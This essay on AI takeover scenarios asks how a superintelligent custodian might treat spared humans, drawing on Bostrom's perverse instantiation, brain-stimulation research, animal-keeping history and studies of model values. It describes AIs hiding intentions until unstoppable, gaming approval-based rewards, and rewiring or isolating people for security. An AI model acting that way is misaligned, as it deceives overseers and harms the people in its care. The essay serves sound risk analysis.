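Bostrom gave the standard version of this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can only do this in ordinary ways, such as answering questions helpfully and making money, and the sponsor grows more satisfied as the AI improves. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. It goes ahead if nobody can stop it, and otherwise may hide the idea until nobody can.

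Bostrom calls this *perverse instantiation*, achieving a goal in a way that fits its wording but not its purpose. The philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, discusses another of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile. The AI might paralyse their faces in a permanent grin. If its makers had ruled out interfering with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

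Bostrom writes that an AI may manufacture contentment even though it knows its makers meant something else. Its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its makers meant, so their intentions matter to it only because it may need to pretend to share them.

Danaher mentions critics who think this assumes a kind of AI that nobody has to build. They have a point, because developers don't give today's models a final goal by writing one sentence into the code, but the problem could still arise through training. If developers reward an AI whenever people say they are satisfied, it might come to value those statements more than people's actual satisfaction.

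### Pleasure, preferences and approval

How badly this could go depends on what the AI values. It might value pleasure, satisfied preferences, or *informed approval*, meaning people endorse how they live while knowing the truth about it, including anything the AI has done to them.

| What the AI values | Easiest way to get it if altered minds count | Easiest way if only people's unaltered judgement counts |
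|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Stimulate the brain | The same, since pleasure doesn't depend on anyone's judgement |
| Satisfied preferences | Make people want what they already have | Give people what they wanted to begin with |
| Informed approval | Make people approve of whatever they learn | Provide a life they would have accepted beforehand, and tell them the truth |

A goal of maximizing pleasure would protect people least, because an AI pursuing it might not even keep humans. Another passage of *Superintelligence* describes an AI that fills the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. The AI runs digital minds in a state of euphoria and leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require. So humans would end up with electrodes in their heads only if the AI's goal specified human pleasure.

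Avoiding suffering isn't a much safer goal. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes a view, found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, that happiness is the absence of suffering, including the craving for more pleasure. People absorbed in a task or in meditation are happy in this sense. An AI with this view could produce the same calm by removing people's cravings, and someone who shares the view might think those people were better off.

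If an AI aims to satisfy people's preferences, it matters when those preferences are measured. Suppose a woman in the town with a camera in every room wants to see the coast. The AI can satisfy her by opening the gate or by removing the wish. But if it counts the preferences she had before it altered her mind, removing the wish achieves nothing. It probably makes things worse, because she also wanted to keep her mind as it was. The AI would still have to let her preferences change in the ordinary way, or it would hold her at sixty to what she wanted at twenty. Nesov's test allows for ordinary change, because it excludes only the lives in which a superintelligence or a swindler reshapes the person.

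An AI that needed people's informed approval couldn't trick them, but it could alter their brains so that they approved of everything, including the alteration itself, even after reading a complete record of it. An AI that only wanted to hear approval could get it even more easily. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research guessed that if an AI took over with some trace of human-related goals, the result would be crude simulated humans praising its work around the clock 99% of the time, an admittedly made-up figure.

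### When an AI would bother

Once an AI custodian has abundant resources, providing properly for people takes such a small share of them that saving resources is a poor reason to alter people instead. Even a slight reluctance to tamper with minds would outweigh the saving.

An AI that maximises a measure of happiness would gain more from the higher scores of manufactured contentment than from the resources it saves. *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, by Berridge and Kringelbach, cites surveys in which about 80% of people rate their mood as positive, for example at 6 or 7 on a ten-point scale. A lucky few may live at around 8. Suppose an AI wants the highest possible total and has 10,000 units of resources. A person in a pleasant town takes 1.01 units and scores 8, while a person in a cell with a perfect electrode takes 1 unit and scores 10. Towns give a total of about 79,200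 and cells give 100,000. Only about 800 points of that difference come from the cells using fewer resources. Even if towns took no more resources than cells, the AI would choose the electrodes, because good circumstances can't push everyone to 10.

An AI whose goal was for everyone to reach only 8 would have much less reason to use electrodes. Bostrom doubts that a limit like this would help. He argues that an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips could never be certain it had made them, so it would keep going to reduce the tiny chance that it had miscounted. Similarly, an AI might choose electrodes because people in pleasant towns have bad weeks. Danaher doesn't know what to make of this reasoning. It seems to require an AI that has no other goals, since almost any other goal would outweigh a one-in-a-billion gain in certainty.

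Security is a better reason for the AI to alter people's minds. In the earlier example of 10,000 people free to roam a continent, ten tried to do the AI serious harm each year, and it had to catch 99.99% of attempts. If it altered people so that only one attempt occurred every thousand years, it would be just as safe without catching anyone. Altering minds could therefore replace walls and cameras. The residents might travel freely and have real privacy, because they would no longer want to do anything the AI needed to prevent.

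Stimulation can also control what people do. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 experiment by psychiatrist Robert Heath's group at Tulane University. They put electrodes in eight structures in a man's brain, labelled each one "rewarding" or "aversive", and gave him a lever and a button to activate them. Earlier experiments had shown that researchers could predictably control animals' behaviour this way.

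The AI's security reason for manufacturing contentment would be strongest just after a takeover, but the AI would probably have too few machines then to operate on billions of brains.

### What brain stimulation has done so far

Scientists have been trying to produce pleasure directly for over seventy years, and the results are much less blissful than Bostrom's example suggests. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) recount in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* that James Olds noticed a rat kept returning to the place where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to do so. Olds and Peter Milner published the discovery in 1954.

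Later experiments found that some rats would choose stimulation over food until they starved. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, rats received continuous stimulation of the same reward pathway for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight. The study presents this as refuting the older belief that long-term stimulation must ruin an animal's health. But these rats received stimulation without pressing anything, so they never had to choose between it and food. A custodian could likewise keep people both stimulated and fed.

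Heath later implanted electrodes in a young man known as B-19, who stimulated himself more than a thousand times in one session and protested when the researchers took the button away. In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues reported the case of a woman whose thalamic electrode, implanted for chronic pain, also produced erotic sensations. She used it all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she sometimes begged for limits on her access, then demanded the stimulator back after a short break. She also had attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

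Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that either patient felt much pleasure. Nobody quoted B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt nice, and the woman described anxiety and extreme thirst. They think the electrodes mostly produced *wanting*, the urge to get something, rather than *liking*, the pleasure of having it. In rats, wanting can increase without liking, as some electrodes make the animals eat more without making them show more enjoyment of the food. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) cites a similar result in people, that cocaine addicts will sometimes work for doses too small for them to feel.

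An AI that judges preferences by what people do could count a thousand presses of a button as a thousand satisfied desires, though the person may have enjoyed none of them. Relying on what people say is also a problem in the woman's case, because she made conflicting requests and an AI could honour whichever one suited its goals.

Doctors use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. It can lift people's mood, but the lift often fades or brings other problems. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients. Seven had periods of elation after doctors changed their settings, usually by raising the voltage, and these lasted about two days. Most of the seven enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer, though two found them a bit too much. Nine of the 18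 had memory problems, six had trouble finding words and five gained weight.

The fading suggests that the brain adapts, though interviews can't show why it happened. A custodian might counter the fading by changing the settings every two days, but stronger stimulation has its own dangers. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a review of Parkinson's patients, reports that euphoria came with insomnia and grandiosity, and that some patients had delusions, gambled or drove dangerously. Berridge and Kringelbach describe another Parkinson's patient who laughed whenever his electrode was on. He found this amusing at first, then annoying, and finally asked the doctors to stop it.

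The evidence on deep brain stimulation for depression is mixed. Pallikaras and Shizgal describe patients who improved quickly, relapsed when the stimulation stopped and recovered when it resumed. But longer randomised trials did not show a clear difference between real and sham stimulation. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that about half of patients responded to stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, in two studies of ten and eleven people. An earlier study of the same target found no significant improvement in patients' "inability to feel".

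These results show the limits of what surgeons can do with a few electrodes, and a superintelligence could presumably do much better. Researchers have already found small "hotspots" in rats' brains where certain drugs increase the enjoyment of a sweet taste. Berridge and Kringelbach say the hotspots have to act together, and that suppressing one can cancel the effect of another. Coordinating them would be hard for a surgeon, but probably not for an AI that understood the whole circuit.

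An AI that only wanted good survey answers might not need to alter anyone to get them. Berridge and Kringelbach cite a study of people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move little more than their eyes. Of those who responded, 72% said they were moderately happy, and only 7% wanted euthanasia. This suggests that an AI could take a great deal away from people and still get good answers. However, the respondents had someone to interpret their eye movements, so the study doesn't show that people would be as happy alone.

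### The blind chicken problem

People already debate whether to alter animals to suit poor housing. Hens on crowded farms peck and injure each other, and blind hens may be less troubled by the crowding. The philosopher Paul Thompson calls this the blind chicken problem. In *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, he lists three ways to use genetics to relieve the stress of intensive farming: reduce what the birds can sense, eliminate some of their drives, or alter the behaviour typical of their species. A custodian could do the same to people in the town with a camera in every room. They might not notice how small their world was, want children, or ever get together to complain.

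The case for breeding blind hens is stronger than it sounds. If the farmer isn't going to build a better barn, a hen that minds the barn less seems better off. Breeding her blind doesn't take away her sight, because she never had any, and under a different breeding plan she wouldn't have existed.

But blindness can also do harm. Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, compared 20 genetically blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. The blind chicks seemed less stressed by isolation and pecked less at their surroundings, but they also weighed less, walked in circles, pecked at the air and stared upwards. The researchers concluded that blindness probably harmed the chicks' welfare. They observed the chicks in home pens, so the study doesn't show whether a blind hen would do better than a sighted one in a crowded barn. It does show that removing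 one source of distress can cause other harm, much as a person who never felt lonely might never bother to make a friend.

*The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe et al., 2014) argues that people who care only about animal welfare still have reasons to worry about breeding blind hens. It also argues that appeals to a hen's rights or her *telos*, her nature as a hen, don't give a more convincing answer. So it is hard to say what is wrong with breeding them, even though many people feel sure that something is.

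The argument is weaker for a custodian than for a farmer because it assumes that better housing isn't available. A farmer can at least point to a tight budget, but a custodian with the power of a star would be altering people to fit a town it could improve while giving up almost nothing.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that a good life takes more than good feelings. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them.

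Later experiments suggest that people's choices may partly reflect attachment to whatever life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. About half chose to stay. When he told them that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the influence of this attachment by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Answers were fairly evenly divided, so the thought experiment doesn't settle whether feeling good is enough.

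The prison result suggests that an AI could also obtain fully informed approval by making real life miserable and then offering people the machine. Nearly everyone might accept, with their minds unaltered. Their consent would show only that they preferred the machine to the life the AI had imposed on them. To learn whether people really approved, the AI would also have to offer them the best real life it could easily provide.

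### Whether rewired people have been spared

Greenblatt counts rewiring people without their informed consent as death, but only if people would consider the change about as bad as death or if it makes them extremely different people. He thinks such outcomes are unlikely. He estimates about an 8% chance that AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something equivalent, will cause many deaths, and about a 4% chance that they will cause extinction.

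He counts humanity as extinct if a takeover causes every human to die, in this wide sense, within 300 years. By that standard, humanity could be extinct even with eight billion healthy, smiling people alive.

Estimates of how often spared humans would flourish depend on whether people with rewired minds count as survivors. Suppose that human bodies survive in 100 possible futures. People flourish in 60, live in cells in 20 and have rewired minds in 20. Spared humans flourish in 60% of cases if the rewired people count as survivors and in 75% if they count as dead, although nobody's life is any better. Anyone who says that spared humans would probably flourish should therefore say whether they count rewired people as survivors.

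Greenblatt's definition seems right for the extreme case. If an AI replaced nearly everything a woman cared about, it would be odd to say that the AI had spared her. Milder changes are harder to classify. A drug that made people a little less restless would manufacture some of their contentment, but it wouldn't turn them into different people, and few would think it as bad as death.

The definition also doesn't cover children whom the AI designed to be content from the start. Like the blind hens, they would have no earlier self for the AI to destroy. An AI could alter only the next generation, kill no one, and within about a century have a population that had never wanted privacy or freedom.

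## What the treatment of animals shows about keepers

Humans have almost complete power over the animals they keep, and their motives resemble some that an AI might have for keeping people. They keep animals in laboratories for data, on farms for what the animals produce, in homes for company, and in zoos to preserve species and show them to visitors.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use chicken farming as an example. Executives who cared mainly about egg production put hens in terrible conditions because that was the cheapest way to get more eggs. Breeders who wanted meat produced some chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Some people dislike this and press farms to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such pressure exists only if someone with some power cares directly about chickens, because wanting eggs gives nobody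 a reason to treat hens well.

The history of animal keeping offers evidence on whether an AI with a narrow motive would improve the lives of the people it spared. If keepers have often made improvements that took few resources, for reasons of their own, such an AI might do the same for people. If they made them only when pushed by someone who cared about the animals, people would need an advocate with power over the AI, and nobody would have that power.

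### Laboratories

Britain's current rules for laboratory animals took effect in June 2026. The Animals in Science Regulation Policy Unit's *Code of practice for the care and accommodation of animals* (2026) is largely about the size of cages, but it also lists three of the five goods (freedom of movement, social contact and meaningful activity) among animals' basic needs, alongside food and water. Under the code, scientists should restrict these needs only as much, and for as long, as a study requires.

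Laboratory cages are still small. The EU requires at least 60 square centimetres of floor, about the area of a sticky note, for a mouse weighing up to 20 grams, in a cage at least 12 centimetres high. FELASA's *Rat housing*, a statement from a European federation of laboratory animal scientists, reports that rats in the EU's minimum cage can't run, climb, burrow or stand upright, although decades of captive breeding haven't removed their drive to do so.

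The rules on company are more generous. Laboratories must house social species in stable groups of animals that get along, and must keep any time an animal is housed alone as short as possible. With a few exceptions, a cat may not live alone for more than 24 hours at a time. The animals must also have things to do and some control over their surroundings. A laboratory can depart from these standards for scientific reasons, but only after an ethical review and with the government's approval.

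If researchers gave animals the space good data required, the same animal would get about the same space everywhere. *Minimum space allocations for housing laboratory animals* (2024), from NC3Rs, a British centre that works to reduce and improve animal research, lists the British and EU minimums alongside American guidance.

| Minimum space | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 22 g | 70 cm² | 70 cm² | 77 cm² |
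| Rat, 350 g | 350 cm² | 350 cm² | 258 cm² |
| Dog living alone, 12 kg | 4.5 m² | 4 m² | 0.74 m² |
| Adult macaque in a group, 8 kg | 1.8 m³ | 1.8 m³ | 0.3 m³ |

The minimum space required for a laboratory mouse is roughly the same everywhere, but the minimum for a dog or a monkey is about six times as large in Britain as in the United States. Scientists in both countries want reliable results from the same species, so the desire for data can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that Europeans who care about dogs and monkeys had more influence over the law. Some American laboratories surely provide more than the minimum.

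Funders can extend the pressure to other countries. Many British funders expect researchers to exceed the legal minimum even when the work takes place overseas, and NC3Rs tells them to treat the largest of the three figures as the minimum wherever the animals live.

Researchers have a reason of their own to improve cages, since poor housing can distort their results, and a little nesting material costs almost nothing. Yet most of the conventional cages that Cait and colleagues could assess had neither nesting material nor shelter.

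The British code also has an exception for farming research. If a project needs animals to live as they would on a commercial farm, scientists can apply to keep them under the ordinary farm rules, so a pig's living conditions can depend on what the scientists want to learn from it.

### Farms

In 2012, 9.6% of American laying hens lived outside cages. By March 2026 the share was 46.4%, according to USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026), and 169 million hens were still in cages. Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* puts the cage-free share at about 48% in May. In the EU, 39.2% of hens lived in cages in 2023, according to the European Commission's *EU market situation for Eggs* (2024). These should all be "enriched" cages, which have a nest and a perch, because the EU banned barren ones from 2012. Worldwide figures are rougher, but most hens probably still live in cages, since China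 has the largest flock and cages most of it.

Letting hens out of cages costs a little more per egg. The economists William Matthews and Daniel Sumner compared three kinds of housing on one commercial farm in 2015. Eggs from an aviary, a barn with several levels where hens move freely, cost about 36% more to produce than eggs from conventional cages. Shoppers pay a larger premium. Over six weeks in February and March 2026, American supermarkets advertised cage-free eggs at an average of $2.43 a dozen and caged eggs at $1.54, according to the USDA. The difference is about 7 cents an egg, or $20 a year for someone who eats 270 eggs.

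Many shoppers who won't pay extra for cage-free eggs will pay extra for other features. In the last week of March, stores advertised nutritionally enhanced eggs from caged hens at $3.06 a dozen and ordinary white eggs from cage-free hens at $1.67.

The growth of cage-free farming came mostly from laws and corporate pledges. In *State Policies for Farm Animal Welfare in Production Practices*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Ufer (2022) observes that cage-free production rose along with both. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* attributes the transition to them, and says that by 2026, bans on selling eggs from farms that don't comply would cover nearly a quarter of the US population.

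In a survey by Caputo et al. (2023), more than half of consumers didn't know whether their grocery store had promised to go cage-free, and only 19% thought it had. A store probably couldn't win much business with a promise most of its customers hadn't noticed. Campaign groups did notice these promises, and they publish lists of companies that break them.

Many companies have broken their pledges to switch to cage-free eggs. The supermarket chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline for selling only cage-free eggs, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, reports that the Humane League, a campaign group, found that Hershey and Campbell's had kept their pledges, while Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods had quietly removed theirs. Companies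 would have had no reason to drop the policy if cage-free eggs had suited them anyway.

American cage-free hens got what campaigners had asked for and little more. About seven in ten live in ordinary barns or aviaries. Only about a tenth of the whole national flock lives in a system that farmers sell as free-range or pastured.

Competition makes it harder for farmers to treat their animals well. PoultryMed's *Trends in European Table Egg Production According to Eurostat Data* lists the Netherlands' early move away from cages and its strict limits on nitrogen pollution among the reasons it lost ground to Poland and Spain. The EU discourages cages at home, but about nine in ten of the eggs and egg products it imports come from caged hens, according to Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026). The value of all its egg imports rose from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in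 2025. The group wants the same rules to apply to imports, and the European Commission plans to propose a similar measure by the end of 2026.

### Homes

Most pet owners want only company from their animals, and they will pay a lot for it. Americans spent about $152 billion on pets in 2024, according to the American Pet Products Association. The country's caged hens lay about 51 billion eggs a year. Going cage-free, at an extra 7 cents an egg, would cost under $4 billion, or about 2.5% of what Americans spend on pets. Hens stay in cages because few people care about them the way they care about dogs.

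A pet's life still has to fit around its owner's. Before the pandemic, surveys by the British veterinary charity PDSA found that roughly a fifth of dogs spent five hours or more alone on a typical weekday. Dogs are intensely social, and their owners know this but have to go to work. Most American cat owners keep their cats indoors, often to protect them from traffic and coyotes, while most British owners let theirs out. Both groups presumably love their cats about equally, so an animal's freedom depends on how much risk its keeper will accept for it as well as on affection.

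Keepers can also lose affection for their animals. About 5.8 million dogs and cats entered American shelters and rescues in 2024, according to the database Shelter Animals Count, and shelters put down roughly 600,000. Many were strays, but their owners gave up about three in ten. Some of those owners had lost a home or fallen ill and had no choice. An AI custodian would not be forced to give up its humans for such reasons, but it could still lose interest in them.

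People have changed their pets' bodies by breeding them for traits they like. The French bulldog was the American Kennel Club's most popular breed from 2022 to 2024. Its flat face and large eyes appeal to people, but a short skull leaves little room for the airway, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe. In a 2024 study of more than 580,000 British dogs, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues found a median lifespan of 11.2 years for flat-faced breeds and 12.8 for breeds with medium-length faces.

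Owners of flat-faced dogs often adore them and pay for surgery to open their airways, and nobody bred the dogs to suffer. Soares and Habryka worried that an AI fond of humans would replace them with a version closer to its own taste. Dog breeding shows how this can happen without hostility or much planning, because each buyer only has to pick the puppy with the sweetest face.

### Zoos

Most mammal species live longer in zoos than in the wild. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared zoo and wild populations of more than 50 species and found this in 84% of them. The gain was largest for species that breed fast and die young in the wild, because zoos protect them from predators, hunger and disease. Species that breed slowly and live longer gained less, and some did slightly worse in zoos than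 in the wild.

Elephants are long-lived animals that have fared badly in zoos. *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants* compared 786 females in European zoos with wild elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and working elephants in Burmese timber camps. The table gives the study's median lifespans, as reported by Live Science's *Zoo Elephants Die Very Young* and National Geographic's *Zoo elephants die much earlier than wild ones*, alongside newer figures for penguins.

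| | Born in a zoo | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant, female | 17 years | 56 in Amboseli (36 if deaths caused by humans count) |
| Asian elephant, female | 19 years | 42 in timber camps |
| King penguin | 21 years | 13.5 in the wild |

Elephants in timber camps lived about twice as long as elephants in zoos, even though the loggers kept them for work and the zoos wanted to preserve them. The timber elephants lived in forest and moved about as they worked, while zoo elephants often had bare enclosures, unstable groups and too much food. So a keeper with a narrow motive can do better by an animal than one that means well, if the work happens to suit the animal's nature.

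Zoos worldwide spent generously on elephants, about $53 million a year on keeping them and more than $540 million in a decade on better facilities. Clubb and colleagues suspected that chronic stress and obesity were killing the animals, but offered this only as a hypothesis to test. They also found that moving an Asian elephant to another zoo raised its risk of death for years. Zoos make such moves partly for breeding, so their efforts to preserve the species were probably shortening elephants' lives.

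Zoos have improved since then. Even at the time, adult African elephants that had entered zoos more recently were surviving better than earlier arrivals. In *Longitudinal Improvements in Zoo-Housed Elephant Welfare*, Finch, Sach and colleagues (2020), who worked for the society that runs Whipsnade Zoo near London, report that the zoo's herd showed little of the repetitive pacing and swaying that distressed elephants develop. The record is better for sea mammals. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions* covers four species, including polar bears and bottlenose dolphins. Before 1990, most of these species lived about as long in zoos as in the wild. Females in zoos now live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long as wild ones.

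A longer life isn't necessarily a healthier one. In *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined chemical marks on DNA that change with age. By this measure, zoo penguins were 2.6 to 6.5 years older than wild penguins born at the same time, a gap similar to that between human smokers and non-smokers. The zoo penguins were well fed and got little exercise. They aged faster but lived longer, because zoos feed frail penguins that would starve at sea. Carnivores in the mammal study also live longer in zoos but are especially prone to abnormal behaviour there.

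Zoos seem to look after animals' bodies better than their minds. Faunalytics' *Some Zoos Want To Do The Right Thing, But…* summarises interviews with 23 big cat keepers at 12 accredited zoos about enrichment, the extras that keep an animal occupied. Some keepers chose enrichment that would look good to the public or maintain the zoo's accreditation, and avoided unnatural-looking objects in case a visitor complained. Others put physical care first because nobody would reprimand them for skipping enrichment. Keepers sometimes removed a new item if the animal showed no obvious response, and they often recorded only that they had provided enrichment, not whether it had helped.

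Twenty-three keepers is a small sample, and people who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated. But their account is plausible, because deaths are easy to count and it takes effort and skill to tell whether a tiger is bored. A custodian that set out to preserve humans could also measure its success by survival, and it might be satisfied with the results even if the people in its care had nothing to do.

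### What each motive provides

An animal's closest equivalent to privacy is a place to hide from its keepers and other animals. With privacy defined this way, the four kinds of keeping compare as follows.

| | Community | Freedom of movement | Meaningful activity | Reproduction | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (data) | Usually, and often by law | A cage, sometimes barely larger than the legal minimum | Some, where the law requires it | When the research needs young animals | A shelter at best, with daily checks |
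| Farm (output), for laying hens | Crowded, with no choice of companions | A cage or a crowded barn | Almost none in a bare cage, some in a barn | None, since hatcheries produce the chicks | A nest in barns and enriched cages |
| Home (affection) | Plenty of human company, less of their own kind | A house, a garden, walks | Play and outings, when the owner has time | Mostly prevented by sterilisation | Usually good |
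| Zoo (preservation) | Usually, but zoos split groups up | An enclosure | Some, partly chosen to please visitors | Planned by the zoo | Limited, since visitors pay to see the animals |

Animals kept out of affection fare best overall, though not in every respect. A laboratory mouse, for example, often has more company of its own kind than a pet dog does. Keepers control reproduction more consistently than any other good, whatever their motive. Hardly any leave it to the animals, for reasons of space, money and breeding plans.

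No kind of keeper provides all five goods, and each tends to withhold those that interfere with its purpose. Zoos put animals on show, farms crowd them, and pet owners leave them at home. Keepers may also fail to provide a good that doesn't interfere with their purpose because nobody thinks of it, as with the nesting material.

### Who brought about the improvements

Keepers have made many improvements for their own benefit, and nearly all of these help animals stay alive. Farmers control disease because sick hens lay fewer eggs. Zoos improved their veterinary care partly because losing an animal such as a polar bear is expensive and embarrassing. An AI that spared humans for similarly narrow reasons would give them medicine and food.

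On whether kept animals do more than survive, the evidence mostly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Voters and campaigners got hens out of cages, and companies went back on the change where they expected no opposition. Laboratories gave dogs and monkeys more space because of the law rather than the science.

But some of the people who cared were keepers themselves. The scientists asking for bigger rat cages work with laboratory rats, and many zookeepers took the job because they love animals. Their concern had to compete with budgets, visitors and habit, which is one reason it achieved so little on its own. So the history supports the claim that somebody has to care, but it doesn't show that a keeper who cares will fail without outside pressure.

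The treatment of animals also doesn't show that people have to care very much about animals to treat them better. American voters regularly approve better treatment for farm animals and then buy the cheapest eggs. According to AGDaily, economists call this the "vote-buy gap", and the Humane Society of the United States counted no defeats among the farm animal measures that had reached state ballots over 20 years. These choices can be consistent rather than hypocritical. A shopper who pays $20 more a year for cage-free eggs gets about one hen out of a cage. A voter who tips the result in a state of ten million people frees about nine million hens and pays the same $20. If she would pay only a thousandth of a cent for each hen freed, voting yes is worth it to her and buying cage-free eggs isn't, at least if she counts only her own money.

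A single custodian would be in the voter's position, able to settle how all humans live with one decision that takes a tiny part of its resources. This favours Christiano's view that very slight caring could be enough. The billionaire who ignores requests for $77 is more like the shopper, who repeatedly faces the same small choice and sees little result each time.

If the custodian is a group of AIs, a few kind ones might improve how humans are treated even if the rest are indifferent. Most egg buyers never thought about hens' cages, and a minority was able to change the industry because the majority didn't much mind. The kind AIs would need some leverage, though, as campaigners had over brands that feared bad publicity.

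### Where the comparison is too gloomy

Human keepers are short of money, but an AI custodian of humans would not be for long. Human keepers also compete with each other, so a farmer who gives hens more room than the law requires can lose business to one who doesn't, as Dutch farmers apparently did. An AI without rivals could be as generous to humans as it liked, but AIs racing each other would be under even more pressure than the farmers to be less generous.

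If Nesov is right in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that an AI with mature technology would have nothing to extract from people, farm animals are not a useful comparison. Zoo animals and pets are more relevant, as are laboratory animals if the AI wants data.

Ignorance also explains some of the harm, since the zoos wanted their elephants to live but didn't know how to keep them alive. A superintelligence could work out why elephants or people die young, and wouldn't have to wait forty years to see whether a new enclosure had helped. This is the best reason to think that an AI that wanted people to thrive would do better than a zoo.

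Pets show that scarcity, competition and ignorance don't fully explain why keepers harm animals. Many owners have enough money, face no competitors, and know that their dog is lonely or can't breathe properly. Pets live better than any other animals that humans keep, but owners still leave them alone, sterilise them and buy flat-faced puppies, because they also want things that conflict with what the animals need.

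A reader of Nesov's essay questioned why AIs trained on human writing would do better than humanity at accepting costs for the sake of others, given its bad record with groups such as indigenous peoples and species that died out because too few people cared. Another reader replied that people do put some effort into saving endangered species and historical relics, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humans in existence. The first reader agreed, but pointed out that humans wouldn't get to choose what "existence" meant, which is also true of elephants in zoos.

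### Where the comparison is too hopeful

Humans care about some animals for reasons an AI might not share. Humans are mammals that raise helpless young, and the tenderness this requires extends to puppies and seals. Laboratory rules show how unevenly it extends to other animals. British law gives a dog several square metres, but in the 2022 comparison it set no minimum space for any fish. The EU allows up to ten adult zebrafish in a litre of water. Zebrafish may well suffer less than dogs, but people also find it much harder to sympathise with an animal that has no facial expression.

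An AI has never raised young, so any sympathy it has must come from its training. Nobody knows whether it would see people more as humans see dogs or as they see zebrafish. If its sympathy depends on resemblance, it might feel much less for humans than for other AIs.

Human keepers also change their minds. The share of American hens outside cages rose nearly fivefold in fourteen years, as campaigners persuaded voters and companies. An AI custodian could keep the same goals for as long as it lasted, so if it started out treating people the way egg producers treated hens in 2012, there might never be a campaign to change that treatment.

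### Whether it would help that humans can speak

Unlike kept animals, people could tell their custodian that they were lonely or that the food was making them ill. The zoos would have found that kind of information from an elephant very useful. People could also suggest solutions that the AI hadn't bothered to look for, or agree among themselves how to share out a limited number of births.

Scientists can already find out what animals want, for example by offering a rat two cages and seeing which it chooses, or by measuring how hard it will work to reach a nest. FELASA cites a range of studies showing that rats want bedding, shelter and separate areas for different activities. The legal minimum space for rats still doesn't leave room for all this. Knowing what rats want made little difference because the people who set the rules gave other things more weight.

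Humans have also kept other humans. Enslaved people and prisoners could explain what was wrong with their lives in a language their keepers understood, but this usually didn't free them until they gained some power or someone with power took their side. Speech helps most when the listener already cares and only lacks information. A weakly kind custodian might be such a listener, but one with a narrow motive would listen only to what served its purpose.

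The ability to speak could even be a disadvantage for people. Farmers can keep thousands of hens together in an aviary because hens can't coordinate an escape. An AI worried about its security would have a reason to separate people, who could use speech to plan one.

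## What current AI systems show about inherited kindness

Today's models are the only AIs trained on a large part of what people have written, so they are the best place to look for any sympathy that training might leave in a custodian. They are polite, patient and apparently concerned about whoever is talking to them. But a custodian could secure people's comfort or approval without leaving them free, so weak kindness would let them flourish only if it included concern for their freedom to run their own lives.

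### What models pick when they have to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied AI models' values by making the models choose between possible states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions of such states, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave pairs of these to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order, so that a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. They then fitted a score to each outcome so that the scores predicted the choices.

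The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60% of the time. So the scores capture a real pattern in the models' choices, though they leave much of the models' behaviour unexplained.

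Some of the values in current AI systems are ugly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's. An AI with these preferences might spare everyone but treat them very unequally.

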